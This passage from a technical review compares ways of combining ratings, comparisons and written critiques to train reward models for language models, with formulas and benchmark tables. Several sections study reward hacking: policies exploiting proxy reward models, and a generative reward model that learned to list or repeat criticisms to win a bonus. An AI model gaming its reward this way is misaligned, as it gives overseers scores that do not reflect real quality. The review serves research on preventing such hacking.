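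They also damaged the ratings by swapping the two scores in up to 30% of pairs. RDPO quickly got worse with a high weight on ratings, but was almost unaffected with a quarter of that weight. In another test, the joint likelihood still beat ordinary DPO when only half of the pairs had ratings. RDPO can't use such incomplete data directly, because its loss needs a rating gap for every pair.

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) extends the same idea to four kinds of feedback in simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft. It adds expert demonstrations and emergency stops to comparisons and ratings, and gives each type its own probability formula. The formula for ratings uses learned thresholds instead of a normally distributed error. When each type kept all its data, combining the four did best or nearly best in four of six tasks. When every combination had the same total amount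 of feedback, the advantage mostly disappeared in the simplest tasks. Combining comparisons with ratings beat the better of the two alone in only two of the six tasks, by margins well within the error. The feedback was synthetic and followed nearly the same formulas as the model, so feedback from real people would probably give less tidy results.

### SMORM: one network with two heads

The joint likelihood needs a single reward that explains both labels. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, do without one. Their method, SMORM, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, attaches two output layers, or heads, to one shared language model. A BT head gives a single score and learns from comparisons. A rating head gives one score for each rated attribute and learns by squared error. With $\phi$ for the hidden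 state, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\eta_S^{\top}[\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l)]\big) \;+\; \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\eta_k^{\top}\phi(x',y')-s_k\big)^2 ,$$

averaged over a set of comparisons and a set of ratings. The two sets need not share any prompts or answers, so a developer can pair a small set of careful ratings with a large set of cheap comparisons. After training, either head can supply the reward, or a developer can average them. One pass through the network produces both.

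The two terms have equal weight by default, which would correspond to $V = 1/2$ in the joint likelihood. But unlike the terms in the joint likelihood, SMORM's two heads affect each other only through $\phi$. Given the labels for A and B, the rating head can predict 3 for both while the BT head puts B ahead by any amount, and the ratings don't fix the level of the BT scores. If the ratings teach the network to represent factual correctness more clearly, for example, the BT head can use that feature too.

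Zhang and colleagues offer two theorems to explain why this should help. According to the first, a high BT score guarantees a reasonable average rating:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\eta_k^{\top}\phi \;\ge\; c\, r_S - \varepsilon ,$$

where $r_S$ is the BT score and $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants. The proof replaces the BT loss with a squared error, so that both heads have an exact solution. It then splits the rating head into a part that points in the same direction as the BT head and a remainder. The first part gives $c\,r_S$, and $\varepsilon$ is the most that the remainder could subtract. The key assumption is that ratings and comparisons agree on average, which is reasonable for most pairs of datasets.

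The result is much weaker than it sounds. Suppose $c$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 2. Answers with BT scores of 4 and 2 are guaranteed average ratings of at least 0 and −1. Actual ratings of 1 and 3 satisfy both guarantees but put the answers in the opposite order. $\varepsilon$ could also be far larger than 2, because it grows without limit as the features approach redundancy, and Zhang and colleagues themselves argue that a language model's features have more dimensions than the data need. The proof also treats the features as given, so it would apply equally to two heads trained separately on the same frozen network and can't show that training them together helps. Its first step also doesn't hold in general, because the two losses can favour different directions.

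The second theorem, which is more relevant here, is that with enough data, each head makes smaller errors when trained jointly than when trained alone. The argument uses Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the data determine a model's weights. Each task adds information about the shared weights, which reduces random variation in their estimates and therefore error in the scores.

This holds if one set of network weights is ideal for both tasks. That assumption rules out the main danger of combining datasets, which is that they may reflect conflicting preferences. If raters reward long answers and the people who compare answers prefer short ones, joint training produces a compromise, and both heads acquire an error that more data won't remove. The proof also relies on statistical results for models in which the data determine a unique set of weights, which isn't true of a network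 with billions of weights. The same argument applies to any additional data on a related task, including more comparisons, so it gives no reason to think that ratings are special.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of training on both depended on the relative weight of the rating loss, which they varied between 0.01 and 10. At 0.1 and 1, the BT head beat an ordinary BT model and the rating head beat an ordinary regression model. At 10, the BT head did slightly worse than the ordinary BT model, and at 0.01 the rating head did slightly worse than the ordinary regression model.

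### SMORM on RewardBench

The main experiments take comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of pairwise preferences. The researchers combined 400,000 of them with UltraFeedback's ratings, or 40,000 with HelpSteer2's. These are the RewardBench averages:

| Base model and number of comparisons | BT model alone | SMORM's BT head | Rating model alone | SMORM's rating head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
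| gemma-2B, 400,000 | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| gemma-2B, 40,000 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B, 400,000 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral-7B, 40,000 | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

Every joint model beat both of its single-label counterparts by much more than the sampling error, which is a little under a point at these accuracies. The rating head gained the most, up to 13.9 points on RewardBench and 12.4 on RM-Bench, both for Mistral-7B with 40,000 comparisons. The BT head also did better on some data unlike its training set. With 400,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2's ratings, gemma-2B scored 83.2% on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, compared with 73.4% for the BT model alone.

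Some of these gains are less impressive in detail. The BT model's RewardBench scores come from an earlier paper, so differences in training could account for part of the gap. More than half of the improvement from 64.2 to 71.0 comes from the safety category, which rose from 66.2 to 81.1. On hard chat, gemma-2B improved from 37.5 to 44.1, which is still below the 50 expected from random guessing. The strongest rival method, GRM, came within 0.3 to 1.5 points of SMORM's BT head in all four rows without using ratings. It adds an ordinary text-generation loss to BT training.

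The rating models were also at a disadvantage because Zhang and colleagues average all five HelpSteer2 attributes, so an extra point of verbosity raises an answer's score as much as an extra point of helpfulness. They show that joint training makes the verbosity and complexity scores vary much less between answers of similar style, so differences in the average depend mainly on helpfulness and correctness. A developer could get some of the same benefit by ignoring verbosity. NVIDIA's regression model that predicted only helpfulness scored 93.0, although it was also much larger.

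Testing whether the ratings themselves help requires keeping the answers the same. A smaller experiment with Llama-3.2-3B comes close. It took comparisons from Skywork80K, a set of about 80,000 pairs, and used only the HelpSteer2 ratings whose answers also appeared in that set, so the ordinary BT model's training data already included all the text. Adding the ratings raised the BT head's score from 65.8 to 69.6. This is the best evidence in the paper that ratings add something to comparisons, but it comes from a single pair of runs, and the joint model also received additional training.

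In another test with the same base model, the researchers converted HelpSteer2's ratings into comparisons and trained both heads on the two versions. The comparisons held no new information, yet the rating head's score rose from 51.3 to 56.8. The same procedure on UltraFeedback raised it from 50.0 to 56.3. When NVIDIA followed its ratings stage with converted ratings, the score fell slightly, but NVIDIA's model had already learned the ratings well. A score of 51.3 is barely better than guessing, so the BT loss probably helped because the model had learned little from squared error. Part of the 13.9-point gain may have the same cause, and that part would come from adding a second loss rather than a second dataset.

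The paper's 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.0 and NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model scored 88.8. The abstract says the smaller model outperforms the larger, but the difference is well within the sampling error. NVIDIA trained the larger model on HelpSteer2 alone, while the smaller one also had a second network that learned from 40,000 comparisons how to weight the attributes. The table of these scores also misplaces the columns for NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B, giving its reasoning score of 93.7 as its average. Its overall score is 92.0.

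### Does joint training prevent reward hacking?

Zhang and colleagues mainly emphasize a different claim, that SMORM's scores are harder for a policy to exploit. Testing this with people would require new judgements throughout training, so researchers usually replace the people with a gold reward model, a larger or better-trained model that stands in for true human preference. The reward model under test is called the proxy. If the proxy's score keeps rising while the gold score falls, the policy is hacking the proxy.

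The simplest such test is best-of-n sampling. The policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt, the proxy selects the one it scores highest, and the gold model scores the selected answer. No training is necessary, and increasing $n$ puts more pressure on the proxy. For comparison with reinforcement learning, researchers convert $n$ into a distance from the original policy,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

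which is 0 for a single answer and about 5 for 405 answers, the largest number in these experiments. A good proxy selects better answers as $n$ grows. A bad one eventually finds the few answers that fool it.

In the main test, the policy was gemma-2B and the gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback. The proxy models were trained on Skywork80K, but the policy's prompts came from Unified-Feedback, so the proxies had to score unfamiliar text. The researchers ran best-of-n sampling and trained the policy with PPO. They removed the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which makes reward hacking easier.

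GRM's gold score rose under PPO but fell in best-of-n sampling as $n$ increased. The gold score of ODIN, which has separate heads for quality and length, rose modestly in best-of-n sampling and fell under PPO. SMORM's gold score rose in both tests and ended above all the others. Its results were similar whether the reward came from the BT head alone or from the average of both heads.

For the most informative baseline, the researchers trained separate models on comparisons and ratings, using the same labels as SMORM, and averaged their scores. Under PPO, this pair resisted hacking better than GRM and ODIN, which supports the idea that ratings make a reward harder to exploit. But in best-of-n sampling it did worse than the BT model alone, because the weak rating model made the averaged score worse. Sharing a network avoided that problem. As in the Llama-3.2-3B experiment, the ratings covered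 only answers already in the comparisons, so the result can't be due to additional text.

When training and test prompts came from the same source, an ordinary BT proxy showed typical reward hacking under PPO. Its gold score rose slowly and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. SMORM's gold score kept rising. However, when the researchers built the proxies on Mistral-7B and returned to unfamiliar prompts, neither the ordinary proxy nor GRM showed clear hacking. SMORM still did best, but the better base model had largely removed the hacking that SMORM is meant to prevent.

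GPT-4o also compared answers from the trained policies on 500 prompts. With 40,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2's ratings, the policy trained with SMORM's BT head beat the one trained with an ordinary BT model 75.7% of the time and the one trained with GRM 69.5% of the time. These differences are large, but GPT-4o was told to consider depth and level of detail, which favours long answers, and Zhang and colleagues don't report length-corrected win rates.

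To explain the hacking, they tracked the five HelpSteer2 attributes during PPO. The policy trained on the ordinary BT model scored higher on complexity and verbosity but lower on the other three, whereas the one trained on SMORM improved on all five. This explanation is less convincing because SMORM's own rating head supplied the attribute scores, and a policy trained on one head of a network is likely to score well on the other. The gold model is more independent, but it is also a reward model of modest size with weaknesses, and a policy could learn to score well on both models without writing better answers.

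### ArmoRM, an earlier way to combine the labels

Joint training was not the first method to put ratings and comparisons into one reward model. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM in stages, with a different job for each kind of label:

1. Start from an existing BT reward model with 8 billion parameters and freeze its network.
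2. Fit a linear layer that predicts 19 ratings from eight datasets, such as HelpSteer's helpfulness, UltraFeedback's honesty and the readability of code.
3. Train a small gating network on comparisons from ten datasets. It reads the prompt and decides how much each of the 19 ratings should count.

The weight on safety can therefore be small for a math question and large for a dangerous request. The final score is a weighted average of named ratings, so a developer can see which ones most affected it.

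The datasets used different scales, so the researchers converted all ratings to a range from 0 to 1. They kept similar attributes as separate outputs. For example, they did not merge the two helpfulness ratings, because people rated helpfulness in HelpSteer and GPT-4 rated it in UltraFeedback, under different instructions. No answer had all 19 ratings, so the regression ignored the missing ones. Most ratings also rose with answer length. To counter this, the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each rating, choosing the multiple so that the adjusted rating no longer correlated with verbosity on UltraFeedback.

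ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the version of RewardBench in use at the time, compared with 83.6 for the BT model that supplied its network. It improved from 65.1 to 76.8 on hard chat and from 86.4 to 97.3 on reasoning, but lost 2.5 points on ordinary chat. Because the network stayed frozen, these gains took very little compute, with the regression running on a CPU and the gating network on a single GPU. The gains also show that a network trained only on comparisons already contains much of the information needed to predict ratings.

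The paper doesn't separate the effects of the ratings, the gating network and the length correction, or test whether the BT model would have improved as much with the same additional comparisons. SMORM's 8-billion-parameter version later matched ArmoRM's RewardBench average of 90.4, which excludes the older test sets that counted towards the 89.0. SMORM used 20,000 rated answers from HelpSteer2 and 80,000 comparisons, while ArmoRM used about 585,000 rated answers and about a million comparisons. But SMORM also had a newer base model and newer data, so training the two heads together can't account for all of the reduction in training data.

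## Do written reasons add anything to ratings and comparisons?

HelpSteer2's annotators also had to explain each preference in writing, which gives the dataset a third form of label. In the example about increasing oxygen emissions, the comparison is just "much better", while the annotator's explanation mentions the capital letters and the false claims about respiration. A reward model could in principle learn more from the explanation than from the comparison alone.

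### What the annotators wrote

The explanations, which NVIDIA calls justifications, average about four sentences. Annotators got little guidance on how to write them, and 7.6% of the samples contained no overall statement of which answer was better. NVIDIA excluded these, leaving 24,698 samples. In some of the excluded samples, annotators had written that the two answers were equal, but they could not record a tie on the form. So at least some of the "slight" preferences in HelpSteer2 were probably forced guesses.

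NVIDIA used a language model to sort the justifications by topic and found that 77.5% discussed helpfulness, 61.4% correctness, 30.3% coherence, 23.6% verbosity and 8.0% complexity. The same annotators had just rated these five qualities, so the topics add little. If the justifications contain new information, it is in the details, such as which fact is wrong or which instruction the answer did not follow.

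### Training a model to imitate the reasons

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to read a prompt and two answers, write a comparison, and finish with a statement such as "@Response 1 is better than @Response 2". A program then reads the winner from that statement. They used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, training the model to predict the annotators' text token by token. The full version used up to three justifications per task and included a copy of each example with the answers swapped, to keep the model from learning to favour one position.

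| Training text | RewardBench | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full justifications | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| One justification per task | 86.1 | 96.1 | 71.7 | 89.5 | 87.2 |
| No swapped copies | 86.8 | 95.8 | 76.1 | 89.5 | 86.0 |
| Only the statement of which is better | 88.4 | 96.4 | 78.7 | 93.4 | 85.3 |
| Only the label, 1 or 2 | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |
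| No training | 84.0 | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 |

The model that judges pairs of answers did best when it learned no reasons, and even then it scored below every model that Wang and colleagues trained to score single answers (91.5 to 94.1). The fairest comparison is with Regular BT, a single-answer model that also learned only which answer won. Regular BT scored 91.5, which is 3.4 points higher than the pairwise model trained on full justifications. About 1.5 points of that gap come from judging pairs instead of scoring single answers, and the other 1.9 come from adding the reasons.

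Wang and colleagues suspect that judging a pair is harder because the model must implicitly score both answers and then compare the scores. They also suggest that a model learns the reasons for a preference more effectively by itself than from human explanations.

A simpler explanation is that the training loss mostly measures how well the model predicts annotators' phrasing, since only one of the roughly one hundred tokens in a justification is the digit that marks the preferred response. The reasons still seem to have helped on hard chat, where the full version beat the bare label by 2.2 points, or about 10 prompts. But the full version scored 6 points lower on reasoning, where four sentences leave little room to check a calculation.

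Wang and colleagues caution that their dataset was small and general-purpose, with about 6,600 tasks and free-form explanations, and that a larger or more structured one could lead to different conclusions. Later studies suggest that supervised training was a large part of the problem, a possibility the paper does not discuss.

### Reinforcement learning for the reward model

A generative reward model writes an assessment before giving its verdict. It is much slower than a scoring model, since it may write hundreds of tokens per judgement. If it only compares pairs, a developer also needs something like a tournament between answers to turn its verdicts into scores for training a policy.

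Developers now often train these models with reinforcement learning, so the reward model becomes a policy that needs a reward. In a common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several assessments of the same pair. Each assessment gets a reward of 1 if it names the answer that people preferred and 0 otherwise. Training makes assessments with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely, without requiring the model to copy anyone's wording.

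A verdict has only two possible values, so a model can get it right by luck or for a bad reason. Suppose six of eight assessments name the right winner, but two of the six rely on a false claim. If each correct verdict earns a reward of 1, the average is 0.75 and training reinforces all six equally. If sound reasons earn a bonus of 0.5, the rewards become 1.5 for four assessments, 1 for two and 0 for two, with an average of 1. Training then reinforces the four sound assessments, discourages the two wrong ones and neither reinforces nor discourages the two that relied on a false claim. The bonus also helps when all eight verdicts are right, because the verdicts alone would give the model nothing to learn from.

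### RM-NLHF rewards agreement with a human critique

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026, Alibaba) measured how often models reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons by comparing their critiques with human critiques of the same pairs in HelpSteer3. Among correct verdicts, the model's critique failed to match the human one 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter generative reward model. In one example, a model picked the better account of the French Revolution but called both accounts factually correct, while the human critique pointed out historical errors in the other. These percentages may overstate how often the models' reasons were wrong, since a model can find a valid reason that the annotator did not mention.

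Their method, RM-NLHF, gives a bonus for matching the human critique. GPT-5-mini lists the main arguments in both critiques and calculates

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of the model's arguments that match a human one and $R$ is the share of the human arguments that the model found. A correct verdict earns the bonus if $F_1$ is above 0.5. If the annotator gave two arguments and the model gave three, one of which matches, $F_1$ is 0.4 and there is no bonus. A wrong verdict earns nothing, however good the critique.

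The researchers tested this grading on 49 critiques that they had labelled as correct or incorrect. GPT-5-mini's judgements matched 24 of the labels when it had no human critique to refer to, and 42 when it compared main arguments with the human critique. The sample is tiny, and people who had read the human critiques while labelling would tend to favour the second method. Still, this is the most direct evidence that the human text contains information that a capable model does not infer on its own.

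Most preference datasets have no critiques, so RM-NLHF also trains a regression model, MetaRM, to predict the reward for a critique. MetaRM learns from HelpSteer3 and then supplies the bonus for pairs from other datasets. The researchers update it throughout training, because its predictions get worse as the generative model's writing changes.

To isolate the effect of the critiques, the paper compares the full method with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without the bonus. That model averaged 61.6% on seven benchmarks, and the full method averaged 63.4%. (The paper gives the full method's average as 64.8%, which does not match the seven scores it reports.) The full method did better on all seven, by 0.4 to 3.2 points.

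Simply mixing the two kinds of data, with the bonus given only on pairs that had human critiques, produced a worse model than rewarding only the verdict on every pair. The researchers attribute this to conflicting reward signals. However, GRPO compares assessments only within a pair, so the larger rewards in one dataset are not directly compared with the smaller ones in the other, and the cause is not clear.

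The bonus also led to reward hacking. When an early version rewarded only $R$, the model learned to list as many criticisms as possible. With $F_1$, long training runs produced models that kept repeating the same criticism, so the researchers told the grader to check for repetition first.

### EnGRICH turns critiques into checklists

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000 came from HelpSteer3 with human critiques and 48,000 had only a label for the better answer. Their method keeps more detail from each critique than a single similarity score:

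1. A large language model, Qwen3.7-Max, turns each human critique into a short list of checkable points, such as "Response B's multiplication result is wrong".
2. A smaller model, the rubric generator, learns to write such lists from the prompt and answers alone, so it can also write them for pairs without critiques.
3. Another model, the verifier, checks the generative reward model's critique against the list and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect.

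With $m$ points matched, $u$ missing and $e$ incorrect, the critique's score is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e},$$

and an assessment with a correct verdict earns $1+0.5q$. Two matches, one omission and one error give a $q$ of 0.57 and a reward of 1.29.

The checklist is also used when all eight assessments of a pair choose the wrong answer. The model receives one of its failed critiques with the verifier's marks, but not the correct verdict, and assesses the pair again. If the new assessment reaches the correct verdict, it replaces the failed one. Meanwhile, the rubric generator keeps training. On pairs without human critiques, it receives a higher reward for checklists that give higher scores to assessments with correct verdicts.

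Li and colleagues compared several training methods on two base models. These are averages over seven benchmarks, with a sampling error of roughly half a point:

| Training | Pairs | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Supervised, imitating human critiques | 12,000 | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| RC-GRPO | 12,000 | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| Verdict rewards only | 60,000 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
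| RM-NLHF | 60,000 | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.2 | 70.3 |

RC-GRPO is an earlier method that splits a human critique into separate reasons and rewards the model for matching them.

RM-NLHF's advantage over verdict rewards nearly disappeared in this rerun, falling to 0.3 points on one model and −0.2 on the other. The original study used 164,000 pairs and different base models, and researchers have little incentive to tune a rival's method. Still, the 1.9-point gain does not seem to carry over easily. EnGRICH's gain of about 3 points is well outside the sampling error.

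Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method, using Gemma3-12B:

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Full method | 70.3 |
| No second attempts | 69.3 |
| No bonus for critiques | 68.2 |
| Checklists used only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques | 67.4 |
| Rubric generator frozen after learning from human critiques | 66.7 |

The last two versions did no better than verdict rewards alone, which scored 67.4. So the human critiques helped only when the checklists extended to the other 48,000 pairs and the rubric generator kept learning during training. This is consistent with the RM-NLHF study, where simple mixing failed.

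In the most direct test, Li and colleagues kept all 60,000 pairs and labels and varied the number of human critiques from none to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000. Benchmark performance improved with each increase. However, the rubric generator's initial training relied on Qwen3.7-Max converting human critiques into checklists, so the run without critiques lacked that training. Adding critiques therefore also added help from a strong model, and the gains can't be attributed to the human reasons alone. A fair control would have Qwen3.7-Max write checklists for the same pairs without seeing the critiques, but the study does not include one.

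### Reasons for a scoring model

Written reasons can also be used to train a reward model that gives scores. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), another NVIDIA study, used a language model to turn HelpSteer3's written feedback into yes-or-no judgements on single answers, such as whether the information is accurate or the code readable. The researchers kept a judgement only if the other annotators' feedback contained a similar one, which cut 1.2 million judgements to about 100,000. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to answer yes or no. Its score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no".

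This model scored 83.6% on RM-Bench and 76.3% on JudgeBench, while a BT model trained on the same prompts and answers scored 78.5% and 68.9%. But the researchers also gave the new model the criterion that best described each benchmark category, which the BT model could not use. When they used accuracy as the criterion for every category, the scores fell to 81.9% and 70.9%. A similar model trained only to judge helpfulness scored 79.9% and 71.4%. Training on many kinds of reasons therefore added 2 points on RM-Bench and nothing on JudgeBench. Most of the remaining improvement came from giving the model a suitable criterion for each category.

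### Data, training method or base model?

A difference in base models is unlikely to explain why justifications failed in HelpSteer2 but critiques helped in later work. In the EnGRICH study, training the same starting model to imitate critiques gave very different results from training it to learn from them through reinforcement learning.

The data probably matter somewhat, since HelpSteer3 includes code and science, while HelpSteer2's justifications helped least on reasoning. But the number of critiques can't be the main obstacle, because EnGRICH improved with 3,000, fewer than HelpSteer2 has. Even with HelpSteer3's better data, training Qwen3-4B to imitate 12,000 critiques left it worse than no training.

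The strongest evidence concerns the training method. RC-GRPO scored 4.5 points higher than the imitation model with Qwen3-4B and 1.4 points higher with Gemma3-12B, although both learned from the same 12,000 pairs and critiques. Human reasons seem to work better for grading a model's writing than as text for it to imitate.

Much of that advantage doesn't depend on written reasons, though. Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone improved the two base models by 3.0 and 4.3 points, and EnGRICH added another 3.3 and 2.9. These additional gains are the best evidence that written reasons complement comparisons, subject to the doubt about Qwen3.7-Max's contribution. It is still unclear whether reasons also add anything to ratings. HelpSteer2 could settle the question because it has ratings, comparisons and written reasons for the same answers, but none of these studies used its written reasons for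 reinforcement learning.

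## Does pooling many existing datasets give a better reward model?

NVIDIA could combine ratings, comparisons and written reasons because its annotators had produced all three for the same answers. Most developers don't have data like this, so they download public datasets, convert every label to one form and train on the whole pool.

If the pooled model scores higher, the gain can come from more data, wider coverage, or different information in the labels. Only the last two make datasets complementary. More data should help about equally on every benchmark, while wider coverage should help mainly on the tasks that the new dataset adds. Different information in the labels should help even when the prompts and answers stay the same.

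### Turning ratings into pairs

The common form is nearly always a pair: a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. Comparisons already fit once the developer drops their preference strengths. Ratings need a conversion rule. Suppose GPT-4 gave four answers in UltraFeedback average ratings of 8.5, 8, 8 and 3. Developers mostly use one of two rules:

- Binarising keeps one pair per prompt, the top answer against a random other one. The loser here would be one of the 8s two times out of three.
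- The all-pairs rule makes a comparison from every two answers with unequal ratings, which gives five pairs here.

Some developers then drop pairs with a small score gap because those labels are noisy. With a threshold of 1 point, three of the five pairs remain, and in all three the rejected answer is the one that scored 3. The reward model then doesn't learn from this prompt how to tell a very good answer from a good one.

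Both rules discard how high the ratings are and how far apart they are, so a 9 against an 8 looks the same as a 2 against a 1 or a 9 against a 1. Binarising also discards half of the answers. Once the labels all look alike, it is easy to forget where they came from. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) describes the binarised UltraFeedback as having a "human preference label", although GPT-4 supplied the ratings.

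### Preference-700K

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, used the all-pairs rule to build one of the most popular mixtures. They wanted a reward model that could stand in for human annotators, and they collected every open preference dataset they considered useful. Where a dataset had scores, they excluded pairs with small gaps, and their cleaning as a whole deleted about 10% of the data. Developers know the published mixture as Preference-700K. These are its eight sources, with the average length of the preferred answers relative to the rejected ones:

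| Source | Content | Source of labels | Pairs | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | General instructions | GPT-4 | 340,025 | +32% |
| UltraInteract | Mathematics, code, logic | GPT-4 | 161,927 | −5% |
| HH-RLHF (helpful part) | Chat | People | 115,396 | +12% |
| SHP | Reddit comments | Reddit votes | 93,301 | +95% |
| HelpSteer | General instructions | People | 37,131 | +30% |
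| PKU-SafeRLHF | Safety | People | 26,874 | −6% |
| Capybara | Long conversations | GPT-4 | 14,811 | −13% |
| Orca | General instructions | GPT-4 | 6,926 | −37% |

The counts add up to about 796,000, so the name would fit if they date from before the 10% cut.

These proportions follow from the rule for converting ratings into pairs, and nobody chose them for their effect on the reward model. UltraFeedback has four answers per prompt, so pairing all of them yields more than five pairs per prompt on average, while HH-RLHF yields one. This makes UltraFeedback 43% of the mixture. If Dong and colleagues had kept only one UltraFeedback pair per prompt, its share would have been 12%. The extra pairs are also not fully independent, because all 340,025 come from about 254,000 rated answers. Together, UltraFeedback and the other GPT-4 datasets make up about two thirds of the mixture, so most of the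 labels used to learn human preferences come from a language model.

Converting ratings to pairs loses more pairs when the rating scale is coarse. Four answers per prompt allow six pairs, so HelpSteer's 8,592 prompts could have given up to 51,552. The table has 72% of that number, compared with 89% for UltraFeedback, which has a finer scale. Most of the missing pairs are presumably ties, where a direct comparison might have added something to the ratings. The conversion also discards HelpSteer's separate ratings for correctness, verbosity and other attributes. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, trained on this mixture and deliberately ignored those ratings, to match real settings where developers don't have them. They then used GPT-4o to score the same answers for helpfulness.

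In the one comparison between mixtures that Dong and colleagues report, a reward model trained on a smaller mixture of HH-RLHF, SHP, UltraFeedback and summaries averaged 67.3 on RewardBench. A model trained on the full collection, which at that point also included two more sets of code and mathematics, averaged 84.7. The first was a Llama-2 model and the second a newer Llama-3 model, so the 17-point difference can't be attributed to the data. However, safety rose by 33 points and reasoning by 24, while ordinary chat rose by 3. The larger mixture added data on safety and reasoning, which suggests that the data contributed to the improvement.

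### How Skywork-Reward-V2 cut 40 million pairs to 26 million

*Skywork-Reward-V2* is the largest pooling project. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, including Preference-700K. Language models wrote the prompts or answers in over 99% of the pairs. More than 95% are in English, and 73% involve information seeking or coding.

The researchers removed a pair if another had the same conversation, chosen answer and rejected answer. If two datasets contain the same two answers with opposite winners, both entries remain, and their gradients under the BT loss cancel when the answers' scores are equal. To avoid training on benchmark prompts, the researchers also removed every pair that shared 13 consecutive words with one. They later searched for matches as short as five words, this time including the answers, and found only stock phrases.

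What remained was still, in their view, mostly unreliable. The first stage of curation used people and language models together, starting from Skywork's earlier set of 80,000 pairs, and went through eight rounds:

1. Language models describe each pair: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what a good answer needs, and a guideline for judging it.
2. People check a sample of pairs against these descriptions. They may use search engines and language models, but the final decision is theirs. Their labels form the gold set.
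3. A reward model trains on labels from language models and takes a test on the gold set.
4. For each gold pair, the system looks for similar pairs in the unverified pool, and looks for more of them when the reward model did badly.
5. Several language models label the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples.

If $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the human choice, the number of new pairs in step 4 is

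$$k = 8 \;\text{ if } p \le 0.5, \qquad k = \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil \;\text{ otherwise.}$$

For each pair that the reward model gets wrong, eight similar pairs are added. For each pair it gets right, four are added if its confidence is 60%, and one if its confidence is 90%. Labelling effort therefore goes where the reward model is weak.

Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the paper's authors, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That comes to roughly 100,000 labels for a final dataset of 26 million pairs.

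The second stage filtered the remaining pairs without people. It kept a pair if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with the existing label. Otherwise, language models judged the pair again. A further filter used a "gold" reward model trained only on the human-verified labels. It kept a pair when the gold model and either the other reward model or the language models agreed with the original label. In a later check on random samples, people agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models had kept and with 92% of the filter's reversals.

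About 14 million pairs failed. The main Skywork models did not use them, but an experimental 8-billion-parameter version trained on some of them with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. It averaged 88.6 over seven benchmarks, compared with 85.8 without the swapped pairs.

### Better labels on the same text

Liu and colleagues tested the curation on an early version of the pool with 16 million pairs. They trained reward models after each round of the first stage, with these average scores:

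| Training data | Seed | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, original labels | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.5 | 72.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with labels flipped | 73.0 | 77.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Filtered by models only | 71.0 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 74.2 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with labels flipped | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.8 | 74.5 |

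With the original labels, eight rounds of extra data added about 2 points. Adding another 12 million uncurated pairs from the second stage did not make the model better than the seed model, which had trained on a tiny fraction of that amount. Yet an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the pool, beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that pooling works by increasing the amount of data.

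The most useful comparison is between the first and third rows. Both draw on the same pool, and flipping returns many of the rejected pairs, so they contain much of the same text and have similar coverage. Their labels differ, and after eight rounds their scores differ by 10.8 points. Flipping without human guidance achieved almost nothing, because a flip helps only if the original label was wrong.

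Liu and colleagues conclude that human curation is crucial. In an experiment on the first round alone, pairs that language models had filtered by themselves improved the score by only 0.1 points, while human curation took it 2.3 points above the seed model. Giving the language models similar human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with letting them judge unaided.

Their next experiment complicates that conclusion. The same annotators curated three similar subsets of data under different conditions:

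| What annotators could use | Score | Gain over seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The same, with descriptions from language models | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 | +3.2 |

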